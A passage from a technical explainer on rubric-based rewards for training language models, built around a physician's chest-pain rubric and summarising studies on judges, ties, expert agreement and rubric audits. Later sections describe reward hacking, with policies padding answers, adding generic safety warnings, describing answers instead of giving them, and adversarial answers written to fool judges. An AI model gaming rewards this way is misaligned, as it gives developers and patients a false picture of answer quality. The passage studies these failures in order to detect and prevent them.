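The medical policies were tested on HealthBench, which scores answers against physicians' criteria, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. Overall ratings made with a question-specific rubric gave the best results. Compared with ratings made without a rubric, they produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Their lead over ratings based on a reference answer was small but consistent. GPQA-Diamond answers can be checked against a key, but on HealthBench GPT-4o-mini marked the final answers as well as supplying the training rewards, so some of the gain there may reflect that model's preferences.

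Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weights can be "brittle" and are hard to tune. They did not test why the overall rating did better, but several reasons are plausible. The judge may have treated some failures as disqualifying, as a gate would, without needing a gate for every question. It could also give partial credit for a criterion that was nearly met, and treat an "important" criterion as vital in one case and minor in another, whereas the weighted sum gave it 0.7 every time. Fewer ties are unlikely to be the reason, because with 16 answers and only ten possible ratings, every group must contain some ties.

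The judge could also have rewarded qualities that no criterion mentioned. This would help if the rubric was incomplete and the judge rewarded the right qualities, but the reward would depend less on what the physician wrote. An overall rating doesn't show which criteria the judge found unmet, so the physician couldn't check or correct it in the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch have the judge assess each criterion separately by default, because when a judge considers several at once, its verdict on one may affect its verdicts on the others.

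Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and are well behind the models of late 2026, which also limits how far the result applies today. A stronger judge might make fewer mistakes on individual criteria, which would help the weighted sum, or it might be better at weighing the criteria together.

Other researchers have since reported gains from the general approach. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived weighted criteria from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and gave the judge source material that the policy never saw. After training with GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter policy earned 71.7% of the available reward on new rubrics. It also improved on four mathematics and science tests not derived from those documents. Improvement on tests with known answers is better evidence than a high rubric score, because the policy was trained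 to raise rubric scores.

### What the written criteria add

A rubric may help only because it passes on information from a reference answer or a stronger model. To examine this, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. The questions came with physicians' criteria, so the researchers could compare human and generated rubrics.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
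|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rating with a rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points over rating without a rubric. Turning the reference answer into criteria added another 4.2 points. A rubric written by a model that had never seen a reference answer did about as well as a reference answer, so some of the benefit seems to come from dividing the judgment into parts.

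The physicians' rubrics did no better than the ones generated from reference answers, even though the test used physicians' criteria. This is encouraging for a developer who has reference answers but can't afford to have experts write every rubric. The generated rubrics still depended on expert knowledge, which came from the reference answers.

The full generated rubric scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another with what appears to be much the same setup, so differences of about a point are probably too small to interpret. In the second comparison, using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. The labels therefore did not visibly help, which suggests that spending days choosing exact weights may not be worthwhile.

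Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls made no difference because it is hard for a language model to predict which mistakes a policy will make. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed. They say the pitfalls are worded positively, but the sample rubric for the bicarbonate case contains one worded as a fault, and a judge could easily mark such an item the wrong way round.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the same judge with and without written criteria on ordinary chatbot requests. They had several small models answer each of 130,000 requests, with varying success. A larger model then wrote yes-or-no questions covering the ways an answer could fail, and gave each question an importance weight from 0 to 100. The judge scored an answer 25 times on each question, also from 0 to 100, and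 the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check a question exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged its result with the judge's. The final score was the weighted average over the checklist.

The researchers used direct preference optimization instead of GRPO. This method trains a model on pairs of answers by making the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the other. The policy wrote two answers to each request, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter policy on four tests. The first two measure whether answers meet specific requirements, and the last two measure general quality against another model's answers.

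| Training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench (all requirements met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a reward model trained on preferences | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge and programs with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Training on the judge's scores made the policy slightly worse on all four tests when the judge had no checklist, but improved it on all four, and on a fifth test, IFEval, when the judge had one. The programs account for some of the improvement, but the policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them. The paper's title is still an overstatement, since the Skywork reward model did better on both tests of general quality, and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

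Viswanathan and colleagues define an acceptable answer as one that meets every item on its checklist. But they average the items, so their reward has the same weakness as the weighted sum that gave B and C the same score. In early experiments, the policy also learned to describe the answer it would give instead of giving it, so they added a maximum-weight item to every checklist that requires the answer to address the request directly.

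### Treating verdicts as evidence of quality

Yes-or-no verdicts with fixed weights produce many ties. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) explains the problems with two alternatives. Replacing each verdict with the judge's probability that the criterion is met changes little, because a confident judge gives probabilities close to 0 or 1. Graded marks vary more, but the gap between a good and a bad mark may be wider for one criterion than another, so criteria with equal weights can have unequal effects.

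Yazdani and colleagues approach the problem as examiners do when they estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, assumes that every criterion in a rubric reflects one underlying quality. Each criterion has a difficulty, and a discrimination that measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones:

chance of meeting a criterion = Φ(discrimination × (quality − difficulty))

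Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when quality matches difficulty. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the criterion's text and the question, and learns from new verdicts as the policy changes. The method estimates each answer's quality as the value that best explains all its verdicts, starting from the assumption that most answers are close to average. GRPO uses this estimate as the reward.

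This method doesn't use the physician's weights. Suppose ruling out a heart attack is hard (difficulty 1), citing the deciding finding and stating uncertainty are moderately hard (0), avoiding contradictions is easy (−1), and all four criteria discriminate equally. With a standard normal starting assumption, A and B both come out at about 0.55, C at 0.06 and D at −0.06. B gets as much reward as A because failing a hard criterion is weak evidence of poor quality. The physician considered that criterion essential because missing a heart attack can kill a patient, and difficulty doesn't measure that. The ranking could change if the network learned that this criterion discriminates much better than the others, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

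Yazdani and colleagues distinguish how much a criterion should count from how much it reveals, and intend their method for rubrics whose criteria measure a shared quality. They tested it on four collections of questions, including ones on medicine and science, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO on the usual weighted sum met 73.4% of criteria on average. Training with the new reward raised that figure by 1.7 percentage points, and raised the score under the original weights by the same amount. Ignoring the weights therefore did no visible harm on average, although rare failures on essential criteria could go unnoticed in an average.

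The two other policies did not show this improvement, with differences of −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7-point improvement could be partly chance. The evidence on ties is more consistent. In all 12 combinations of policy and question collection, the new reward produced 2% to 58% fewer tied pairs of answers than the weighted sum.

The method can also reduce the time spent on judging, which was the slowest part of training in the paper's measurements. After each round of verdicts, it estimates which remaining criterion would reveal most about the current group of answers and sends that one to the judge next. With half the criteria judged, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the ordinary weighted sum with every criterion judged. In medicine and science, judging half the criteria shortened each training step by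 about a quarter. For the physician's rubric, the developer would want the judge to check the heart attack criterion every time, even when the method estimated that it would reveal little.

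## Testing the rubric against expert judgement before training

A rubric based on careful interviews, with well-chosen wording and a sensible scoring formula, can still rank diagnoses differently from the physician. The developer can measure how often this happens by comparing the rubric's ranking with verdicts that experts reached without it. Some faults appear only after a policy has trained on the rubric, but finding the others beforehand takes a few hours of expert time and can prevent a wasted training run.

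### A test on held-back verdicts

The test uses pairs of diagnoses of the same patient because, under GRPO, only score differences within a group affect training. A judge can therefore score every diagnosis of a patient a little too low without doing harm, but if it ranks the worse diagnosis above the better one, it trains the policy to write more like the worse one.

1. The developer collects cases that nobody used in writing the criteria, and the policy, before any training on the rubric, writes two diagnoses of each.
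2. The physician picks the better-reasoned diagnosis in each pair and notes why. She does this before she writes the rubric, or the developer asks a colleague who has not read it, because someone who knows the criteria may judge by them.
3. A second physician judges the same pairs separately.
4. The judge scores every diagnosis with the rubric. In another run, the same model rates the diagnoses without it. The developer counts how often each run ranks a pair as the physician did, with a tie counting as half a match.
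5. The physician reads the pairs on which the rubric disagreed with her and sorts them by reason.
6. She revises the rubric, and the developer repeats the test on fresh cases.

The run without a rubric matters because a current language model has already learned a good deal about medicine. It might match the physician on two-thirds of the pairs unaided, and if it still matches her on two-thirds with the rubric, the rubric has added nothing. A rubric can even make the judge less accurate. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of rubrics meant for use across many questions, reports that a smaller judge, Qwen3-32B, was worse at predicting people's preferences with one of the study's best rubrics than with no rubric.

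The developer should also include enough pairs in which one diagnosis overlooks an emergency, and count those separately.

### An example with 100 pairs

In a hypothetical test on 100 pairs, the two physicians agree on 80. The rubric matches the first physician on 68, and the judge without a rubric matches her on 65.

Another 100 pairs would give somewhat different numbers. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* measured on *n* pairs is:

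margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The rubric's margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 100) = 0.091, or about 9 percentage points either way, so its true rate of agreement could plausibly lie between 59% and 77%.

That margin doesn't directly show whether the judge does better with the rubric than without it. Both runs covered the same pairs, and both get most of the easy ones right. Only the pairs that one run got right and the other got wrong can show which run is better, so the developer needs a paired test, which uses only those pairs. Suppose the results break down like this.

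| | Judge without rubric matches the physician | Judge without rubric does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Rubric matches the physician** | 55 | 13 |
| **Rubric does not** | 10 | 22 |

The two runs differ on 23 pairs, and the run with the rubric does better on 13 of them. If the rubric made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about two times in three. Even in the most favourable breakdown, where the run with the rubric does better on three pairs and worse on none, chance would produce such a split a quarter of the time. A result of 68 against 65 therefore can't show that the rubric helped, whatever the breakdown. At the rates in the table, the developer would need about 1,000 pairs for a 3-point lead to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

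A judge could agree with either physician on more than the 80 pairs on which the physicians agree with each other. If each physician independently departs from a shared view equally often, each must match that view on about 89 pairs for the two to agree on 80 (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80). A judge that had learned the shared view perfectly would then match either physician on about 89. The rubric's score of 68 could therefore rise by about 21 points, more than the 12 that separate it from the physicians' 80.

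The rubric's 32 misses provide the most useful information. Suppose the second physician also disagreed with the first on 10 of them. Any rubric that agreed with one physician on those pairs would disagree with the other, so they are weak evidence about the rubric's wording. On the other 22, both physicians disagreed with the rubric.

Suppose 12 of these 22 have the same cause. In each, the rubric gave a higher score to a diagnosis that ruled out a heart attack because a blood test was normal. But the nurse had taken the blood within an hour of the pain starting, too early for that test to rule one out. The judge correctly found that the diagnosis cited a finding from the chart. The physician had never thought to write that the timing mattered, because everyone she works with knows it.

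A single new criterion might fix the 12 misses that share a cause, raising the rubric's agreement with the expert from 68 pairs to at most 80. It could also reverse some of those 68 pairs, so the developer should apply the revised rubric to all 100. If the 32 misses had 32 different causes, adding criteria would be a poor remedy, and the developer might get further with a broader standard or an overall rating.

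A second person should sort the misses too, without seeing the physician's categories, because her own explanations may be unreliable.

The retest needs fresh pairs because the revised rubric will almost certainly do better on the pairs that prompted the revision. Suppose the old rubric matches the physician on 68 of 100 new pairs and the revised one on 80. If these results are treated as two separate samples, the difference falls just short of statistical significance. A paired test, which compares the two rubrics on each pair, can still detect the improvement. If the revised rubric is right on 15 pairs where the old one was wrong, and wrong on only 3 where the old one was right, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

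### Lawyers judging with and without a rubric

The test assumes that an expert's direct comparison is a better guide to quality than the rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this assumption with 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience.

The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, and included drafting counterarguments to a court brief and checking a contract for terms that a change of ownership would trigger. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. They therefore had an intended order for the answers that did not depend on either method of judging.

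For each task, a lawyer either used the rubric to score one answer from each level or compared such answers in pairs without the rubric. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparing two answers | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
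| Win rate of the higher-quality answer | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking matches the intended order, and −1 means it is reversed. The win rate is the share of individual judgments that favoured the answer from the higher level, so guessing would give 0.5. The two win rates differed by 0.127, with a 95% interval of 0.067 to 0.186.

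The correlation of 0.908 makes individual lawyers look more accurate than they were, because it pools everyone's judgments on a task. Each combination of task and quality levels had about 17 comparisons. If 17 people each have a 67% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling did not help the rubric scores in the same way, because averaging removes random differences between lawyers but can't add a quality that the criteria don't measure.

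When Yang and colleagues compared excellent answers with intermediate ones, the individual criteria usually did not separate them. The two earned the same points on 75% of criteria. The excellent answer earned more on 14% and fewer on 11%.

Eight language models that repeated the exercise also did better when comparing answers directly than when applying the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher-quality answer 89.0% of the time by direct comparison and 46.5% of the time with the rubric. GPT-5.4 did worse with the rubric partly because of criteria that deduct points for faults. It deducted more from better answers, possibly because they were longer and gave it more to criticise. Without the deductions, it ranked the excellent level above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. The lawyers' rubric scores changed little without the deductions, so a developer who tested the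 rubric only with human markers could miss this problem.

Length complicates this result because the excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the higher-quality answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. To test the effect of length, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer in 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3% originally.

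The researchers divided the original advantage of 20.3 points over guessing into a part that goes with length (*L*) and a part that doesn't (*Q*). They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter now hurt it:

before: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

after: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

This gives *L* = 13.3 points and *Q* = 7.0, so about 66% of the preference advantage was associated with length (95% interval roughly 44% to 94%). This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and the rewriting may have changed more than length. Under the same model, the win rate for answers of equal length would be 57.0%, not far above the rubric's 54.2%, but the gap is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different sets of comparisons.

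A developer can check for the same problem in the 100 pairs. If the physician chose the longer diagnosis in 75 of them, a program that always picked the longer one would match her more often than the rubric does. The developer would then need pairs in which both diagnoses are of similar length to learn anything about reasoning.

There are other reasons not to conclude that rubrics in general are this poor. The prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together, while real work is often strong in one respect and weak in another. The supplied rubrics may also have been a bad fit for the differences the prompt created, since most criteria in the five that the researchers examined closely concerned completeness. Finally, the lawyers who compared answers had no rubric, while those with a rubric scored answers one at a time, so the study can't separate the effect of written criteria from the effect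 of seeing two answers side by side.

The most experienced lawyers gained least from comparing answers. Comparisons beat rubric scores by 5 points among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience and by 19 points among those with four to seven. If comparisons did better because they let lawyers use tacit knowledge that the criteria leave out, the most experienced should have gained most. These groups are small, but the pattern fits better with the simpler explanation that choosing between two answers is easier than scoring one.

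At the lawyers' median speed, a physician would need just over three hours to judge 100 pairs and about 32 hours to judge 1,000.

### When judges agree with one another

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that agreement among language models is a poor substitute for asking physicians, although it would be cheaper to obtain. In September 2026 they tested three language models and Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict but no explanation, on criteria and answers from seven public benchmarks that people had already rated. They later added a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider. Every judge received the same text for each criterion, with no marked examples.

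Seven of the nine sets of answers used graded scales, such as 1 to 5. On all seven, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human ratings. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. The gap was widest for replies by AI assistants, where agreement averaged 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. The narrowest gap was 0.61 against 0.50.

The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident and found that the language models had given the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if errors were independent. Larger models and more reasoning did not change the overall pattern, and a vote among judges was never reliably more accurate than the best single judge. If five judges had applied the rubric in the example, all five might have accepted the early blood test.

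Their exploratory explanation is that human raters follow conventions that aren't in the criteria. For one set of answers, essays by students learning English, the grammar scale describes level 1 as having errors "throughout" and level 2 as having "many errors". Trained raters who have read hundreds of such essays know roughly how many errors a typical learner makes, while a judge with only the text has to guess how many count as "many". Both raters gave one essay level 2 for grammar, but every judge in the original comparison gave it level 1. Across all the essay ratings, people gave level 4 or 5 in 36.3% of cases, while none of those judges did so in more than 4.2%.

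By a similar convention, a physician's department might accept a brief reason for excluding a heart attack in a healthy 20-year-old but expect a much fuller one in a 60-year-old smoker, although the same criterion, "adequately considers the alternatives", applies to both.

The researchers inferred the conventions from the judges' errors, but did not test whether writing them down or adding examples would remove those errors. The errors could instead come from tendencies the models share from training, overly literal readings of the criteria or a tendency to avoid top marks. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the Decider, which received the same text and no examples. One version of it matched the essay ratings exactly 51.0% of the time, almost the same as the 51.4% exact agreement between the two human raters.

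The written criterion was also sometimes a better guide than the raters. One answer claimed that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Two of three raters called it entirely accurate, while the judges marked it only partially accurate. A developer should therefore show the physician each case where the rubric disagrees with her before changing it, because she may decide that her original verdict was wrong.

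### What a reference answer contributes

Rubrics look much better in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), which used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, on subjects from chemistry to English. Two fairly inexpensive models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote answers and then graded all of them three times. Here "rubric" means everything the judge received for marking, including the official answer where the examining board had published one.

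With that material, the choice of judge hardly mattered. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in marks, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. More expensive judges gave much the same marks as cheaper ones. More reasoning effort in answering raised one model's marks by up to 14.3% of full marks, but more reasoning effort in judging changed a judge's average mark by at most 0.6%.

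Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 questions and had the same judges mark the same answers again. The reliability figure is the share of variation in marks that reflects real differences between answers rather than differences between judges.

| What the judge received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

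Removing the criteria made no measurable difference, but when the official answer was removed as well, the judges became less consistent and gave higher marks. They could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but were much less able to do so on questions they could check only against the official answer. Without that answer, the marks depend partly on whether the judge can answer the question.

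This experiment can't fully support the claim in the paper's title. Each judge marked the reduced versions only once, and just five of the 12 questions separated the answers clearly enough to be informative. No human marked any answer, so the study measures only whether the judges agree with each other, which Rao and Callison-Burch show can be weak evidence of agreement with people. In two useful checks, blank answers always scored zero and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. But those are the easiest answers to mark, so the checks provide little evidence that a judge can tell two decent diagnoses apart.

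The essays are the closest match to expert reasoning, but all six sets received almost the same marks, whether or not the judges had a detailed rubric. Without human markers, it is unclear whether the essays were equally good or the judges were unable to distinguish them.

In the chest-pain case, "pericarditis" alone would not be enough, so the physician could write a reference diagnosis that includes her reasoning. The developer can then add a third run to the test, in which the judge sees this diagnosis but no criteria. If the judge agrees with her as often in this run as it does with the rubric, the criteria may not be worth writing. The result may depend on the kind of work. In the medical training experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, criteria drawn from a reference answer did better than the reference answer alone.

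### Auditing the rubric itself

The developer can also test a rubric before asking physicians for any verdicts. Roy and colleagues propose an audit with four parts:

- Structure: does each criterion measure one thing, avoid contradicting itself and describe something the judge can observe?
- Reliability: do different judges, repeated runs and paraphrases of a criterion give similar scores?
- Fit with preferences: does the rubric predict which answer people prefer?
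- Resistance to exploitation: how easily can an answer score well while violating the purpose of the criterion?

For the last part, one model reads a criterion and writes answers designed to satisfy its wording but not its purpose. The judge scores them out of 10. Another model, which isn't shown the judge's score, decides whether each high-scoring answer is a real exploit. The fool rate is the share of attacks that score at least 7 and that this model confirms as exploits. People who checked a sample agreed with 72.7% of its exploit labels, so the rates are approximate.

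The researchers audited rubrics from six methods on four collections of human preferences, and no method did best on everything. Agreement between judges was a poor predictor of a low fool rate. The two methods with the highest agreement, 0.58 and 0.56 (where 1 is perfect agreement), had fool rates of 33% and 52%. The method with the lowest agreement, 0.32, also had the lowest fool rate, 30%.

Roy and colleagues repaired their rubrics in two ways. First, they kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. Length, for example, distinguished the answers in many pairs but did not predict which one people preferred. This filtering raised agreement with people's preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%. The gain is about the same size as the gap in the invented example, but the researchers used up to 3,000 new pairs from each collection, enough to show that it was unlikely to be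 due to chance.

The other repair was to rewrite criteria in response to successful attacks, for instance by stating what should not earn credit. This reduced the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed (0.531 to 0.519). The physician could write such a clause for the early blood test: "A normal blood test earns no credit unless the diagnosis shows that enough time had passed since the pain began." More than a third of the attacks still succeeded, and a policy in training has far more attempts than the attacker did.

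Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, look for faults in a rubric's text and weights without scoring any answers. They list nine kinds of fault, including subjective language, missing criteria, duplicated criteria and criteria that are easy to exploit. They introduced eight of these into sound rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault. It was right 56.7% of the time, and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. A developer who asks a model to check a rubric will probably get reports of faults that aren't there.

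A set of 17 measurements, such as how relevant and how repetitive the criteria were, identified the fault 75.0% of the time. But the researchers calculated them by comparing each damaged rubric with its undamaged original, which a developer doesn't have.

They also checked whether the weights matched the importance of the criteria. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by experts, less essential criteria tended to get more points. However, GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential by playing a panel of five experts, so the disagreement could be the model's mistake.

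Real physicians can do the same check in a few minutes. Five of them mark each criterion as essential or not, without seeing its weight, and the developer compares their votes with the weights. Aich and colleagues also calculate how much credit an answer keeps when it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. This calculation would have shown that the weights in the physician's rubric let diagnosis B tie with C.

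## Finding and repairing gaps in the rubric during training

Before training, the developer tested the physician's rubric on diagnoses that the policy could already write. Training changes what the policy writes, so a rubric that did well in that test can rank later diagnoses badly.

In an invented example, the rubric ranks ordinary pairs of diagnoses correctly 80% of the time, but only 20% of the time when one of the two contains padding, such as a list of diseases the patient clearly doesn't have. If padding appears in 5% of pairs before training, the rubric ranks 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77% of all pairs correctly. But padding earns credit, so training makes it more common. Once it appears in 60% of pairs, the same rubric ranks only 44% correctly, which is worse than chance.

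Two faults could cause this. The judge may credit criteria that the padded diagnoses don't meet, in which case a more accurate judge or clearer wording would help. Or the judge may apply every criterion correctly, but the rubric has no criterion that penalizes padding, in which case a more accurate judge would still reward it.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed a study to separate the two faults. Their paper, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came from Scale AI, as did *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric generated by a language model. They ran the training twice in each subject, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three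 leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers but had no influence on the training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the previous check and calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged that most of what the policy was newly getting credit for was missing from its answers. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. HealthBench scores were also better with the stronger judge. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then slipped to 27.7%, while the one trained with the stronger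 judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score.

A test before training might not have revealed how much worse the weak judge was. When the researchers compared both judges' verdicts with those of medical experts on about 3,200 criteria, the weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) scored 76.3 and the strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) scored 80.2, where 100 is perfect agreement. Yet during training, the weak judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one.

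The researchers sorted 53,447 incorrect credits into three types. The table adds an invented example of each.

| The judge credits a criterion when the answer | Share | Example | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets only part of it | 36.0% | "Cites the heart tracing and explains what it shows" passes a diagnosis that only cites it | Two criteria, with most of the weight on the explanation |
| Only implies what it requires | 34.6% | "Rules out a heart attack" passes a diagnosis that confidently names pericarditis | "States a finding that makes a heart attack unlikely" |
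| Contains something related | 29.4% | A remark about angina passes for a discussion of a heart attack | "Discusses a heart attack; angina alone does not count" |

Both judges made the three types of error in nearly the same proportions, so clear wording matters even with a good judge. Language models described and sorted the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. Compound criteria, which require several things, deserve particular attention because in a third of all cases, the judge gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

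The judge's instructions can also change what a criterion requires. Under this study's instructions, an answer need not contain every item that a criterion lists after "such as", "for example" or "including". If a physician wrote "rules out other emergencies, including a torn aorta", the judge would therefore pass a diagnosis that ruled out other emergencies but never mentioned the aorta.

Having a panel of three leading models check every answer is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They had the policy write ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns what the criteria require. Once they stop converging, further training is probably no longer useful. In all four runs, this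 measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or very near it. The measure can't reveal a missing criterion, though, because it compares the policy only with answers written to satisfy the same rubric.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

To study the second fault, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to those of the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel judged each pair of answers with the rubric and, separately, without it.

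The panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't. On 432 questions, there was a clear majority winner both with and without the rubric. The panel switched from the untrained model's answer to the trained policy's on 304 of these when it used the rubric.

The judges without a rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

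| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy covered more but was less accurate and strayed further from the question. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The stronger judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

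The judges without a rubric still had instructions that named the qualities in the table, two of which count directly against padding. They were also told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. These instructions may have strengthened their preference for the untrained model. The researchers had checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, but no physician compared the whole answers. The result is therefore good evidence that the rubric and these instructions reward different things, but weaker evidence about which answers a physician would prefer.

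### Presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' contents explain much of the conflict. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a warning, while absence criteria reward it for avoiding something or getting something right, such as by making no false medical claims. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical rubrics into these classes. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence criteria carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither class.

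| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
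| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a stated fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The largest improvement was in safety warnings, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer without thinking about the patient.

The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer could mislead. For example, a physician knows that a diagnosis should mention her patient's ECG, but she can't predict that the model will confuse two drugs.

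Longer answers can contain more errors even if the policy gets the same share of its claims wrong. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims has one error on average, and an answer with 30 has three. The study's figures fit this explanation. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims was about the same (a correlation of −0.01).

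These are correlations, and the researchers did not train a policy on a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away. They also ran training only once for each combination of subject and judge, so chance could have affected the size of the differences.

HealthBench provides a partial comparison, because absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in the physicians' rubrics. When judging with and without the rubric both gave a clear winner, the rubric favoured the trained policy while the judges without it favoured the untrained model on 33% of questions, compared with 70% for the generated rubrics. The questions also differed, so the balance of criteria may not fully explain the lower rate. Even on HealthBench, the policy's score rose from 21.2% to 30.8% while its overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A rising HealthBench score is therefore weaker evidence of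 better answers than it looks, including in other teams' studies that rely on it.

The physician's original rubric is better balanced than the ones in the study. Its only absence criterion, "contradicts nothing in the chart", carries 0.9 of the total weight of 2.9, or 31%. But this criterion doesn't cover false general claims about medicine. Suppose the policy writes a diagnosis, E, that meets all four criteria but also discusses a dozen irrelevant diseases and makes two false claims about drugs. E scores 1.0, while the concise diagnosis A, which meets every criterion except stating its uncertainty, scores 0.897.

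If the physician adds "every medical claim is correct", with a weight of 0.9, the order changes:

- A scores 3.5 ÷ 3.8 = 0.921.
- E scores 2.9 ÷ 3.8 = 0.763.

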